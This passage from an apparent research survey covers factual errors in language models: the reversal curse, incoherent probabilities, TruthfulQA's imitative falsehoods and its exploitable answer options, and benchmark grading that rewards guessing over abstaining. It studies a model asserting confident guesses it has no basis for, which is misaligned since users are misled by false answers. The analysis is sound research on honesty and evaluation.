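REFLEX made its answers much more consistent but had almost no effect on their accuracy, and the same happened on two other sets of questions. A plausible reason accuracy barely changed is that REFLEX's constraints contain no outside information. If a model is wrong about a fact and also about the reasons for it, the solver can make the errors agree. Kassner and colleagues examined 50 of REFLEX's wrong answers. About 30% involved false beliefs that the solver had failed to correct, and another 30% were missing an important rule. The model also generated some bad rules, such as concluding from "some people don't mind not moving for an hour" and "breathing is a kind of movement" that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour.

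### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a left-to-right model can learn the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" in training without becoming any more likely to produce "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", even though the second sentence follows from the first.

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people, using names and descriptions written by GPT-4. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that pairing the names and descriptions at random kept the facts from overlapping or conflicting with the pretraining text. For 30 people the name always came first, and for another 30 the description did. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept this order. Berglund and colleagues then asked the model about the facts in new wordings and in both directions.

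When the description had come first in training, the largest GPT-3 gave the right name for 96.7% of the descriptions but the right description for only 0.1% of the names. When the name had come first, it scored 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. (Descriptions are harder to match exactly than names, which partly explains the 50%.)

A score of zero could conceal partial learning, so they also compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random one and found no detectable difference. Using larger models, a different model family, more facts, or extra examples that stated other people's facts in both orders didn't help.

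GPT-4 easily reversed a statement that appeared in its prompt. The failure therefore concerns what a model retains from training, and it can occur even when the model is able to make the inference.

Berglund and colleagues looked for the same problem in real facts by asking GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named them 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they asked for the child of each parent, it succeeded 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but failed to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning result, because they didn't know what text GPT-4 was trained on. GPT-4 might also have declined some questions because it was trained to protect people's privacy, but Llama models without such training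 showed the same gap.

Berglund and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Training on "A is B" adjusts a model's parameters to predict B from A. This may add information about B to the model's representation of A, but nothing in that training step rewards adding information about A to its representation of B.

If this is right, a different training objective should help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. A modified fine-tuning method then raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and also got far better results on reversal tasks. They explain that the problem persists even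 with trillions of words of ordinary text because most things come up rarely, so many facts may appear in only one order (few texts, presumably, name Tom Cruise's mother before him).

Evidence about current models is less direct. Half of the recall questions in Calderon and colleagues' benchmark are reversed, so reversal may account for some of the facts that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded but failed to recall. However, a single wrong answer to a question that wasn't reversed was also enough for a fact to count as not recalled. Pres and colleagues still list asymmetric generalization among the faults of today's models, citing Berglund and colleagues' 2023 result.

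### Probabilities that don't add up

The probabilities a model assigns can also contradict each other. The probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1, and if two events can't both happen, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Probabilities that satisfy all such rules are called coherent.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, gave Qwen3.8-27B 160 short texts and told it that exactly one of three labels applied to each. They asked whether the label was X and, separately, whether it was not X. When they computed the probability of yes to each question from the first word of the model's answer, the sum of the two differed from 1 by 0.293 on average. In 196 of 480 cases, the model in effect answered no to both questions. When they asked the model to state its probabilities instead, the average error fell to 0.122, and the model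 more often erred by answering yes to both.

They ran Qwen without letting it reason first, and they note that other models may do better. They cite one comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 was almost perfectly coherent on statements and their negations. BERT was far less coherent, often completing a sentence the same way with or without "not".

To test many rules at once, Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, treated a model's probabilities as betting odds. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. They gave models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked about the next day's return. In one case, a model gave these probabilities, with returns measured in standard deviations:

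- between −1 and 0: 0.4000
- between 0 and 1: 0.3833
- between −1 and 1: 0.8167

The first two probabilities should add up to the third, 0.8167, but they add up to only 0.7833. Suppose a bettor trades at these probabilities as prices, buying a third of a unit on each of the two narrow ranges and selling a third of a unit on the wide one. If the return falls in the wide range, one of the purchased bets pays out and covers the bet the bettor sold. If it falls outside, no bet pays out. Either way, the bettor keeps the difference in price, (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3 ≈ 0.011.

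For any set of events, the measure of incoherence is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee per unit staked:

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for event $i$, $b_i$ is the stake on it (negative for a bet sold), and $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens under outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise. A profit of 0.002 also means that one could make the whole set coherent by moving each probability by at most 0.002.

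Across 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the average profit on 14 related questions ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models tended to make more accurate forecasts, although accuracy varied much less. Irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, and one of the most harmful was a user's comment that their gut feeling was around 70%. Randomness wasn't the main cause, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs.

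Those results come from asking each question in a separate session. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared.

### Does a contradiction mean that the model has no belief?

Whether contradictions show that a model has no beliefs depends on how much a belief requires, as with Fierro and colleagues' two definitions. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner and colleagues expect a system that believes something to get its implications right. By that standard, Macaw had no clear belief about whether a pine is a plant. REFLEX counts a statement as a belief if the model answers yes when asked whether it is true, which would give Macaw two contradictory beliefs.

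The stricter definition is too strict if it demands perfect coherence, because few would conclude that people who make incoherent probability judgments about a matter believe nothing about it. Li and colleagues cite research showing that people make such judgments systematically. For example, the probabilities they give to three mutually exclusive and exhaustive possibilities tend to add up to more than 1.

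A contradiction may also come from how the questions are asked. Qwen's two kinds of probability erred in opposite directions on the same questions, so using only one of them would give a misleading picture of the model's "real" beliefs. GPT-OSS-120B gave coherent answers to grouped questions, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between two explanations. The model may have had a coherent view that separate questions failed to bring out, or it may have made the numbers add up only because the questions appeared together.

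In *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models*, Hase, Diab and colleagues (2023) defend describing language models as having beliefs. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a belief is just a state that carries information, separate from any desire or goal, which means that even a thermostat has beliefs. They then check how belief-like a model's states are, for instance by testing whether its answers are logically consistent and whether correcting one answer also corrects those that depend on it. They conclude that the models they tested had only limited belief-like qualities. If belief is a matter of degree, one contradiction doesn't show that a model has no beliefs.

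One objection is that a definition of belief that includes thermostats is too weak to support claims about honesty or lying, which require a belief that an assertion can contradict. Another is that answers may be poor evidence of belief. Berglund and colleagues point out that models learn to predict what people would write, so a model might have inferred a fact and still not state it. Andrews and Sarkar warn that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not correspond to "true" beliefs.

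Coherent answers aren't sufficient evidence of belief. Li and colleagues note that a system could satisfy every rule in their test by assigning a probability of 1/3 to each of three labels and 2/3 to each negation, whatever the text.

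## Popular falsehoods learned from human text

Rewording a question or checking related facts can expose a false answer only if the model contradicts it somewhere. Some false answers never vary, because many people believe them and have written them down. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) report that GPT-3 generated the popular myth that goldfish have a three-second memory, and repeated it when they reworded the question. They call such an answer an imitative falsehood, a false answer that has a high likelihood in the kind of text the model learned from.

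### Why predicting text can reward a false answer

Lin and colleagues contrast imitative falsehoods with errors that come from poor learning. GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123, which is really 152,643. People presumably don't write 14812 there very often, so a model that learns its training text better should make fewer errors like this. (Guesses about facts that a model never learned have yet another cause.)

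With a popular superstition, learning the text better can make things worse. Suppose that 60% of the answers to "What happens if you smash a mirror?" in the training text mention seven years of bad luck, and 40% say that you get broken glass (these numbers are invented). Let $q(a)$ be the share of answer $a$ in the text and $p(a)$ the probability that the model gives it. Pretraining minimizes the average loss

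$$L = -\sum_a q(a) \log p(a)$$

which is smallest when $p$ equals $q$. With natural logarithms, a model that reproduces the 60–40 split has a loss of about 0.67. A model that gives the true answer a probability of 90% has a loss of about 1.42, so training pushes it back towards the superstition. And if the finished model always prints its most probable answer, it will mention bad luck every time, although 40% of the text got it right.

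A smaller model may not have learned the superstition. The smallest version of GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues tested, with 350 million parameters, answered the mirror question with "You smash a mirror." The largest, with 175 billion, predicted seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues expected larger models to produce more imitative falsehoods in general, a pattern they call inverse scaling.

### How the benchmark works

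TruthfulQA has 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law, conspiracies and superstitions. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tested them on the largest GPT-3 model, and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437 "filtered" questions. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, which they did not test on GPT-3 beforehand. Because of the filter, GPT-3 scores lower than it would on an unselected list of misconceptions.

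Lin and colleagues judge answers by literal truth about the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false even though it is true according to astrology. They graded the answers themselves without knowing which model had written them. They gave each answer one of 13 labels, each with a fixed truth score between 0 and 1. A "mostly true" answer gets 0.9, while a hedged falsehood gets 0.2, such as answering "I'm not sure of the exact percentage, but I think it's around 10%" when asked how much of the brain people use. Answers that score at least 0.5 count as truthful.

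A model is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" always gets the full score for truth. Lin and colleagues therefore score informativeness separately, by how much an answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. For a question about what happens if you smash a mirror, "You smash a mirror" scores 1 for truth and 0 for informativeness, while "I have no comment" scores 0.1 for informativeness. The same reply scores 1 for informativeness when the question is who won the 2032 presidential election, because nobody could have answered that.

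For comparison, one person answered 250 randomly chosen questions, with internet access and about two minutes for each. GPT-3 had no internet access, so the person's advantage may partly come from looking things up.

| Answers (%) | Truthful | Truthful and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 94 | 87 | 6 |
| GPT-3 175B, standard prompt | 20 | 18 | 79 |
| GPT-3 175B, "helpful" prompt | 58 | 21 | 42 |
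| GPT-3 175B, "harmful" prompt | 13 | 11 | 87 |

The standard prompt consists of ordinary trivia questions with correct answers. The "helpful" prompt adds instructions to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. With the helpful prompt, GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of questions, the best result of any model in the study, but mostly because it declined to answer. The share of truthful answers rose by 38 points, while the share that were both truthful and informative rose by only three.

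The "harmful" prompt contains sample answers in the style of a conspiracy theorist. GPT-3 was asked under each prompt what conditions the sweetener aspartame causes. It listed cancer, diabetes and autism under the harmful prompt, but under the helpful one it generated the answer that aspartame was not known to cause any health problems. Both answers came from the same parameters, so a false answer to one prompt shows what GPT-3 rated as likely in that kind of text, and its answer may differ in another kind. Lin and colleagues considered it hard to establish whether a model "really" knows an answer that it fails to give.

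### Did larger models do worse?

Lin and colleagues tested several sizes of GPT-3, GPT-2, UnifiedQA (a version of T5 fine-tuned to answer questions) and GPT-Neo/J (similar to GPT-3 but trained on different text). The largest model in each family was generally less truthful than the smaller ones. This claim needs some care, as the results for GPT-3 with the standard prompt show. I calculated the last column from the two before it.

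| GPT-3 parameters | Truthful (%) | Informative (%) | Truthful and informative (%) | Truthful share of informative answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 | 19.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 | 22.4 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 | 20.2 |
| 175 billion | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 | 18.6 |

Truthfulness fell by almost half as model size increased, but about a fifth of the informative answers were true at every size. The small models scored better mainly because more of their answers had no real content. GPT-Neo/J's truthfulness also fell, from 43.6% with 125 million parameters to 26.8% with 6 billion. Of the informative answers from these two models, 19% and 20% were true, although the figure reached 28% for a model of intermediate size. Larger models could still do more harm, because more of their answers were both false and specific enough to mislead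 someone.

However, evasive answers can't fully explain why larger models were less truthful. Lin and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice version that compared the probabilities a model gave to a fixed set of true and false answers, so the model couldn't give an evasive answer. The largest GPT-Neo/J was still 12% less truthful than the smallest, and no model did significantly better than random guessing.

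The filter doesn't explain the trend either, although it exaggerates GPT-3's final drop. On the 380 unfiltered questions, GPT-3's average truth score fell from 0.378 for the smallest model to 0.258 at 6.7 billion parameters, then rose slightly to 0.284 at 175 billion.

### Are the errors really imitations?

A model might fail these questions because their grammar or style confuses it, not because it learned popular falsehoods from human text. If so, larger models might well stop giving the false answers. Lin and colleagues ran three checks to separate the two explanations.

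TruthfulQA also tested GPT-Neo/J, which had not been used to filter the questions, and found that larger models were again less truthful. A quirk specific to GPT-3 would probably not have carried over, whereas a misconception common on the internet should affect any model trained on similar text. But the two model families have similar architectures, so they could share a weakness unrelated to imitating human text.

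They then changed one to three words in each question to turn it into simple trivia. GPT-3's answer that fortune cookies originated in China was false, but its answer that chocolate chip cookies originated in the United States was correct. It also answered falsely that broomsticks can be used for flying, and correctly that mops can be used to clean floors. In every model family, larger models answered these control questions more truthfully. This is good evidence against the grammar explanation, because the grammar hardly changed. It is weaker evidence for the imitation explanation, because the new questions may also be easier in other ways.

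As a last check, TruthfulQA used a program to paraphrase its questions, with edits to preserve the meaning. Scores barely changed, and the largest GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J models still did worse than the smaller ones. GPT-3 said one lemming jumping off a cliff would make the others follow, however the question was phrased. The errors therefore seem to depend on the subject rather than the wording.

None of these checks examines the training text, so they don't show how often the false answers appear in it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily rule out weaknesses related to a question's meaning. Still, imitation explains all three results, unlike the alternatives they tested.

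### Why paraphrase tests miss these errors

A model that answers that goldfish have a three-second memory, however the question is worded, is as consistent as the always-Antwerp model, but its error is harder to notice because many readers already believe it. Checking the answer with a second model may not expose the error. Lin and colleagues compared the largest model from each of their four families, and for 25% of the questions, all four gave a false and informative answer.

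Some wrong answers on TruthfulQA are less stable. Lin and colleagues compared only average scores before and after paraphrasing, and averages can hide changes in individual answers. Faghih and colleagues found such changes in GPT-4.1's answers to a fifth of the questions. A paraphrase test can flag those questions, but on the rest a tester needs an answer key to tell which stable answers are false.

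### After models learned to follow instructions

Lin and colleagues doubted that making GPT-3 five times larger would help much, and recommended fine-tuning models for truthfulness. Developers soon tried similar approaches. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human preferences, WebGPT can search the web, and an Anthropic model was trained to behave as if it were always prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. All three did better than the original GPT-3 when writing their own answers.

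On the multiple-choice version, scores rose with size again among the largest InstructGPT and Anthropic models, and also for Gopher, which DeepMind had pretrained on more carefully filtered text, but they rose very slowly. Lin and colleagues extended InstructGPT's trend in a straight line and estimated that a model with $10^{20}$ parameters would score only 48%, compared with 95% for a person. They expected faster progress in practice, since the line was based on three data points.

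Models have since improved quickly on TruthfulQA. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), Lin, Chua and Evans tested newer models on a revised version with two answer choices per question. They estimate that the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was close to human performance, although nobody had tested people on this version. The most capable models now tended to score highest. Inverse scaling, where larger models score worse, had disappeared even in base models, which have only been pretrained. Lin and colleagues were unsure whether it had also disappeared when models write their own answers.

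Chat models still scored well above base models of similar general ability. This suggests that post-training makes models more likely to give the true answer over the popular false one. General ability matters too, because a model can't correct a myth about goldfish memory if it has learned nothing else on the subject. Some researchers seek a similar effect without further training by adjusting a model's activations while it answers.

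Recent scores are hard to compare. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara et al., 2026) reports that the top score on one public leaderboard in May 2026 was 66.9%, from Granite 3.3 8B Instruct. A model with only 8 billion parameters is unlikely to be the best available, so the leaderboard probably omits stronger ones. We can therefore learn little from it about how often the leading models of 2026 repeat popular falsehoods.

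### Picking the right answer without the question

Multiple-choice tests are easy to score, but the options can reveal which answer is right. The original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA paired one correct answer with four or five wrong ones. Lin and colleagues scored each answer separately, but other researchers later gave models all the options at once, which lets the models compare them.

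Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed how much this can help. One question asks whether water can be turned into wine. Three of the four options are versions of "yes": because of miracles, because Jesus did it, or that it is possible. Only one option can be correct, and if either of the first two were, the third would be too, so both can be eliminated. Of the two that remain, "no" is the better guess because it is the odd one out among the original four, and the odd one out is usually right. Turner and Kurzeja calculated that such tricks could reach 79.6% accuracy without the question. A language model applying them reached about two thirds.

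Lin, Chua and Evans responded with the two-answer version, choosing each wrong answer to match the right one in format and length where possible. Scores on the old and new versions correlated closely, and nearly all models did better on the new one. The researchers concluded that models had not been exploiting the extra options much. The higher scores are weak evidence for this, since guessing gets 50% with two options and about 20% with five. The correlation is stronger evidence, although more capable models would tend to score higher on both versions anyway.

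The new version also has problems. Namjoo and colleagues cite an experiment by Chandak and colleagues (2025) in which a small Qwen3 model, fine-tuned to choose between the two answers without seeing the question, was right 83% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from knowledge rather than stylistic clues. Many of the answers are complete sentences, and a model that knows about goldfish can reject "a goldfish's memory is three seconds" without the question.

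Namjoo and colleagues therefore tested features that contain no knowledge of the world. For each answer, they recorded the number of negation words, whether the answer opened with one, the rate of hedges such as "probably", the number of words, the average word length and how varied the words were. A simple classifier (logistic regression) used these six features to label individual answers as true or false. On questions it had not trained on, it labelled 68.9% of answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

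Most of this came from negation. Without the two negation features, accuracy fell to 58.2%. The word "nothing" appears in 61 of the true answers and none of the false ones. This partly reflects the subject, because the correct answer to a question about a superstition is often that nothing happens. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that a negative answer is often appropriate in a test of misconceptions.

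Other benchmarks have worse problems. HaluEval QA pairs correct answers with hallucinated ones, and the same six features separate them with 94.4% accuracy. The hallucinated answers average 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for the correct ones, so length alone is enough to identify most of them.

### A cleaned version with 476 questions

To remove these clues, Namjoo and colleagues gave each pair of answers a score for how strongly it reinforces them:

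$$b_i = \sum_f |\beta_f|\,|\Delta_{i,f}|\;\mathbf{1}[\Delta_{i,f}\,\bar{\Delta}_f > 0]$$

$\Delta_{i,f}$ is the difference in feature $f$ between the right and wrong answers of pair $i$, measured in standard deviations. $\bar{\Delta}_f$ is the average difference over all pairs, and $\beta_f$ is the classifier's weight for that feature. A pair such as "Nothing happens" and "You will have bad luck" scores high because its right answer contains the negation, as right answers usually do. The procedure removes the pair with the highest score, retrains the classifier and repeats until the classifier does barely better than chance. It then puts back any pairs that can return without restoring the clues.

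This left 476 of the 790 pairs in the two-answer version, and the classifier's accuracy on them was 52.2%. The old and new rankings of 14 open models had a correlation of 0.915, where 1 would mean the same order. Random sets of 476 pairs gave 0.961 on average. The clues therefore don't seem to determine which of these models does best, but a ranking can't show whether they raised every model's score.

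Cleaning also changed what the benchmark covers. The cleaned version keeps 78 of the 100 questions in the "misconceptions" category, but only 6 of 22 about superstitions and 3 of 16 about nutrition. Superstitions are among the clearest examples of falsehoods that people repeat, so although the cleaned version is less vulnerable to guessing, it tests some of the original subject less thoroughly.

The clues matter more when researchers use TruthfulQA as training data. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize true statements from the internal representations of nine language models, then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs of answers in which the false answers were longer, hedged and full of negations. With Llama 3.2 3B's representations, the classifier trained on the full benchmark chose the true answer only 26.7% of the time, far below chance, compared with 45.0% after training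 on the cleaned version. It had apparently learned to treat negation as a sign of truth. On ordinary factual questions, cleaning made no significant difference for any of the nine models.

### Which conclusions survive

Tricks that exploit the answer options don't affect the main results from 2021, because GPT-3 wrote those answers itself and people graded them. GPT-3 did repeat popular falsehoods, and imitation of human text remains the best explanation. The claim that larger models are less truthful applies to a particular generation of models, and even there it holds largely because the small models gave empty answers, which counted as truthful.

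High scores on TruthfulQA have become harder to interpret, since models may have learned the answers from the benchmark. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) searched the web for TruthfulQA questions together with their correct answers and found exact or near-exact copies of 47% of them. Their search missed some copies that people could find, so the true share may be higher. Across the 12 benchmarks they examined, models tended to be more accurate on questions that appear online. Lin, Chua and Evans note that developers may also use TruthfulQA, or questions like it, as a target during post-training.

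A model that has learned to reject the goldfish myth may still repeat a less famous one. Lin and colleagues warned that a good score on general misconceptions doesn't establish truthfulness in specialized fields. Pretraining still rewards models for predicting whatever people write, including errors that no benchmark covers.

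## Guessing when the fact was never learned

Popular myths are common in training text, but many other false answers concern facts that are rare in that text or missing from it. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. Probably no one had spread a false date for the model to imitate, and its three different answers suggest that it had not stored any date.

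### How often a fact has to appear

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how accuracy depends on the number of training documents that support a fact. They ran a program over 2.1 terabytes of training text to identify the people, places and things in each document, and counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had around ten such documents, and more than 55% of those that had 10,000.

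The counts are rough, since only a third of the 300 documents that Kandpal and colleagues sampled and read contained enough information to answer the question. But counting pairs of names worked better than counting single names, which Petroni and colleagues had done for LAMA. When two names occurred together in fewer than five documents, the frequency of either name alone did not predict accuracy.

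People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion. It barely changed on questions that had few, most of which the first model had already got wrong. This is good evidence that the number of relevant documents itself affects accuracy.

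*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often people write about a subject. Its test, PopQA, has 14,000 questions made from Wikidata triples. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, the best GPT-3 model got 19% right, hardly more than the 15% that a model with 6 billion parameters got. As with LAMA, some of the correct answers were probably guesses.

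The two papers disagree about whether larger models help. Mallen and colleagues found that size mainly improved recall of popular facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that it also improved recall of rare facts, steadily but slowly. Extending their trend line, they estimated that BLOOM would need $10^{18}$ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. The paper's introduction gives $10^{15}$ for competitive accuracy on rare facts. These extrapolations from 2022 probably no longer hold, since Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded at least 95% of the Wikipedia facts in their test.

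Models can also look facts up. Giving GPT-3 a retrieved Wikipedia paragraph raised its accuracy on PopQA by 7 points. On the least popular questions, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and a search component beat GPT-3 without one. But misleading paragraphs sometimes lowered the scores of large models on popular subjects. Mallen and colleagues therefore had the system search only when a question was about a less popular subject, which improved results by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3.

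### From judging statements to generating them

Rarity explains why a model lacks a fact, but not why it guesses instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing partly to pretraining and partly to how developers test models afterwards.

Their argument about pretraining relates generating statements to a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Divide all plausible statements into a set $V$ of valid ones, which includes "I don't know", and a set $E$ of errors. The model's error rate, $\text{err}$, is the total probability it gives to $E$. Any such model can also act as a judge. It accepts a statement if it gives the statement a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. To test the judge, draw half the statements from the distribution of the training text, which the argument assumes is free of errors,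 and half at random from $E$. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share that it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"), then

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Let $A$ be the set of statements that the judge accepts. The term $\delta$ is the difference between the probability that the model gives to $A$ and the probability of $A$ in the training distribution. The inequality follows in four steps:

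1. Twice the judge's error rate is the training probability outside $A$ plus the share of errors inside $A$.
2. Every error inside $A$ has a model probability above $1/|E|$, so the share of errors inside $A$ is at most the probability that the model gives to them.
3. The training probability outside $A$ is at most $\delta$ more than the model's probability outside $A$. That probability covers the remaining errors and some valid statements, which have at most $1/|E|$ each and so at most $|V|/|E|$ together.
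4. Adding these up gives $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \le \text{err} + |V|/|E| + \delta$.

Suppose Marta Velden's birthday never appeared in a model's training text, although people who write about it always give the right date. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates gives each one 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. When it is used to classify responses as valid or not, it therefore rejects all of them. This is correct for the errors and incorrect for the true date, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is one half. Since $A$ is empty, $\delta$ is zero. The bound is then $1 - 2/364 \approx 0.995$, slightly below the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

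A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. It puts all its probability on a response that people in this example never give, so $\delta$ is 1 and the inequality allows an error rate of zero. Models can therefore avoid errors on unlearnable facts, but only if $\delta$ is large.

Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because if a model gave the statements in $A$ too much or too little probability overall, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce its loss. A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration, because it compares totals at only one threshold. Post-training can disturb calibration. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

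### Facts that appear once

To estimate how many facts a model will lack, Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing. If a text gives many people's birthdays only once, there are probably many more people whose birthdays it doesn't give at all. The share of observations that occur exactly once estimates the probability that the next one will be new. Let $\text{sr}$, the singleton rate, be the share of $N$ training examples whose question receives an answer only once. For facts with no pattern, the bound becomes

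$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

with a probability of at least 99%, where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. If 20% of birthday examples are singletons, a calibrated base model should get roughly 20% of birthday questions wrong, or more. The correction for sample size shrinks slowly. With a million examples it is about 0.12, which reduces the guaranteed error rate to about 8%. With 100 million it is about 0.015, and the guaranteed rate is 18%.

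The bound is consistent with a model getting every singleton right. An ideal learner could memorize them all and make errors only on birthdays it had never encountered, and Kalai and colleagues prove that such a learner can come close to the bound. Real models do much worse, judging by BLOOM's 25% accuracy on questions with around ten relevant documents.

Several assumptions are unrealistic, such as that training text contains no errors and that each fact has only one possible wording, but relaxing most of them would raise the error rate. An exception is the assumption that facts have no pattern, which suits birthdays but not languages or birthplaces, because a model can often guess those from a person's name. Other errors don't come from missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it processes tokens rather than letters, while DeepSeek-R1 spelled the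 word out and correctly found one.

Whether hallucination is inevitable depends on whether abstention counts as an error. Kalai and colleagues argue that it is inevitable only for base models, since a program with a database of answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, claim to prove that every computable model must hallucinate. They list all models and all inputs, then define the "true" answer to each input so that it differs from the output of the model at the same position in the list. Any output that differs from the true answer counts as a hallucination, even "I don't know". Their other main proof uses the halting problem, where the model must answer yes or no to whether a given computer program will ever stop, a question no algorithm can answer in every case.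 The proofs show that no model can answer everything correctly, but a model that can abstain doesn't have to assert anything false.

### Why guessing pays on tests

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with any chance of being right then maximizes its expected score by guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading guide could still rate "I don't know" below an answer that contains hallucinations.

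They propose adding a confidence threshold $t$ to each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. For a model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% confident should then abstain, because a guess is worth $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points on average. Under ordinary grading, the same guess is worth $+0.6$.

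Some national exams already penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold for answering explicitly, both in mainstream benchmarks, such as programming tests, and in specialized hallucination tests. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary because the harm an error does depends on the situation, but they argue that when the threshold is explicit, the best policy is always to answer when confidence exceeds it. Access to search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

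The argument is weakest in its causal claim that benchmarks shape how models behave, which the paper supports with a survey of benchmarks rather than an experiment. The mathematics shows only that guessing is the best strategy on such tests. The proposed confidence threshold, like any other, also works only if the model is well calibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated model gives up correct answers when it abstains. If it abstains on 100 questions with 60% confidence in each answer, it avoids about 40 wrong answers and loses about 60 right ones. Other researchers look inside the network for signs that the model doesn't know the answer.

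### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

The examples used to teach a model to answer questions may also encourage it to guess. If the examples contain facts the model never learned in pretraining, they train it to give answers it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model.

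They first tested which facts the model already knew. They asked each question using ten prompts with different solved examples, and recorded the most probable answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. They labelled a fact unknown if none of these 170 answers was right, as happened for 36% of the facts. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

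The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and they did little harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on the test questions had fallen. When every training fact was unknown, test accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8% between these two points, and accuracy on facts the base model had always got right fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

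Long training alone doesn't explain the damage. A model trained on facts that it had sometimes got right scored 43.6% at the best stopping point and 43.2% after 50 passes. Across all the mixtures, a simple formula fitted the results well:

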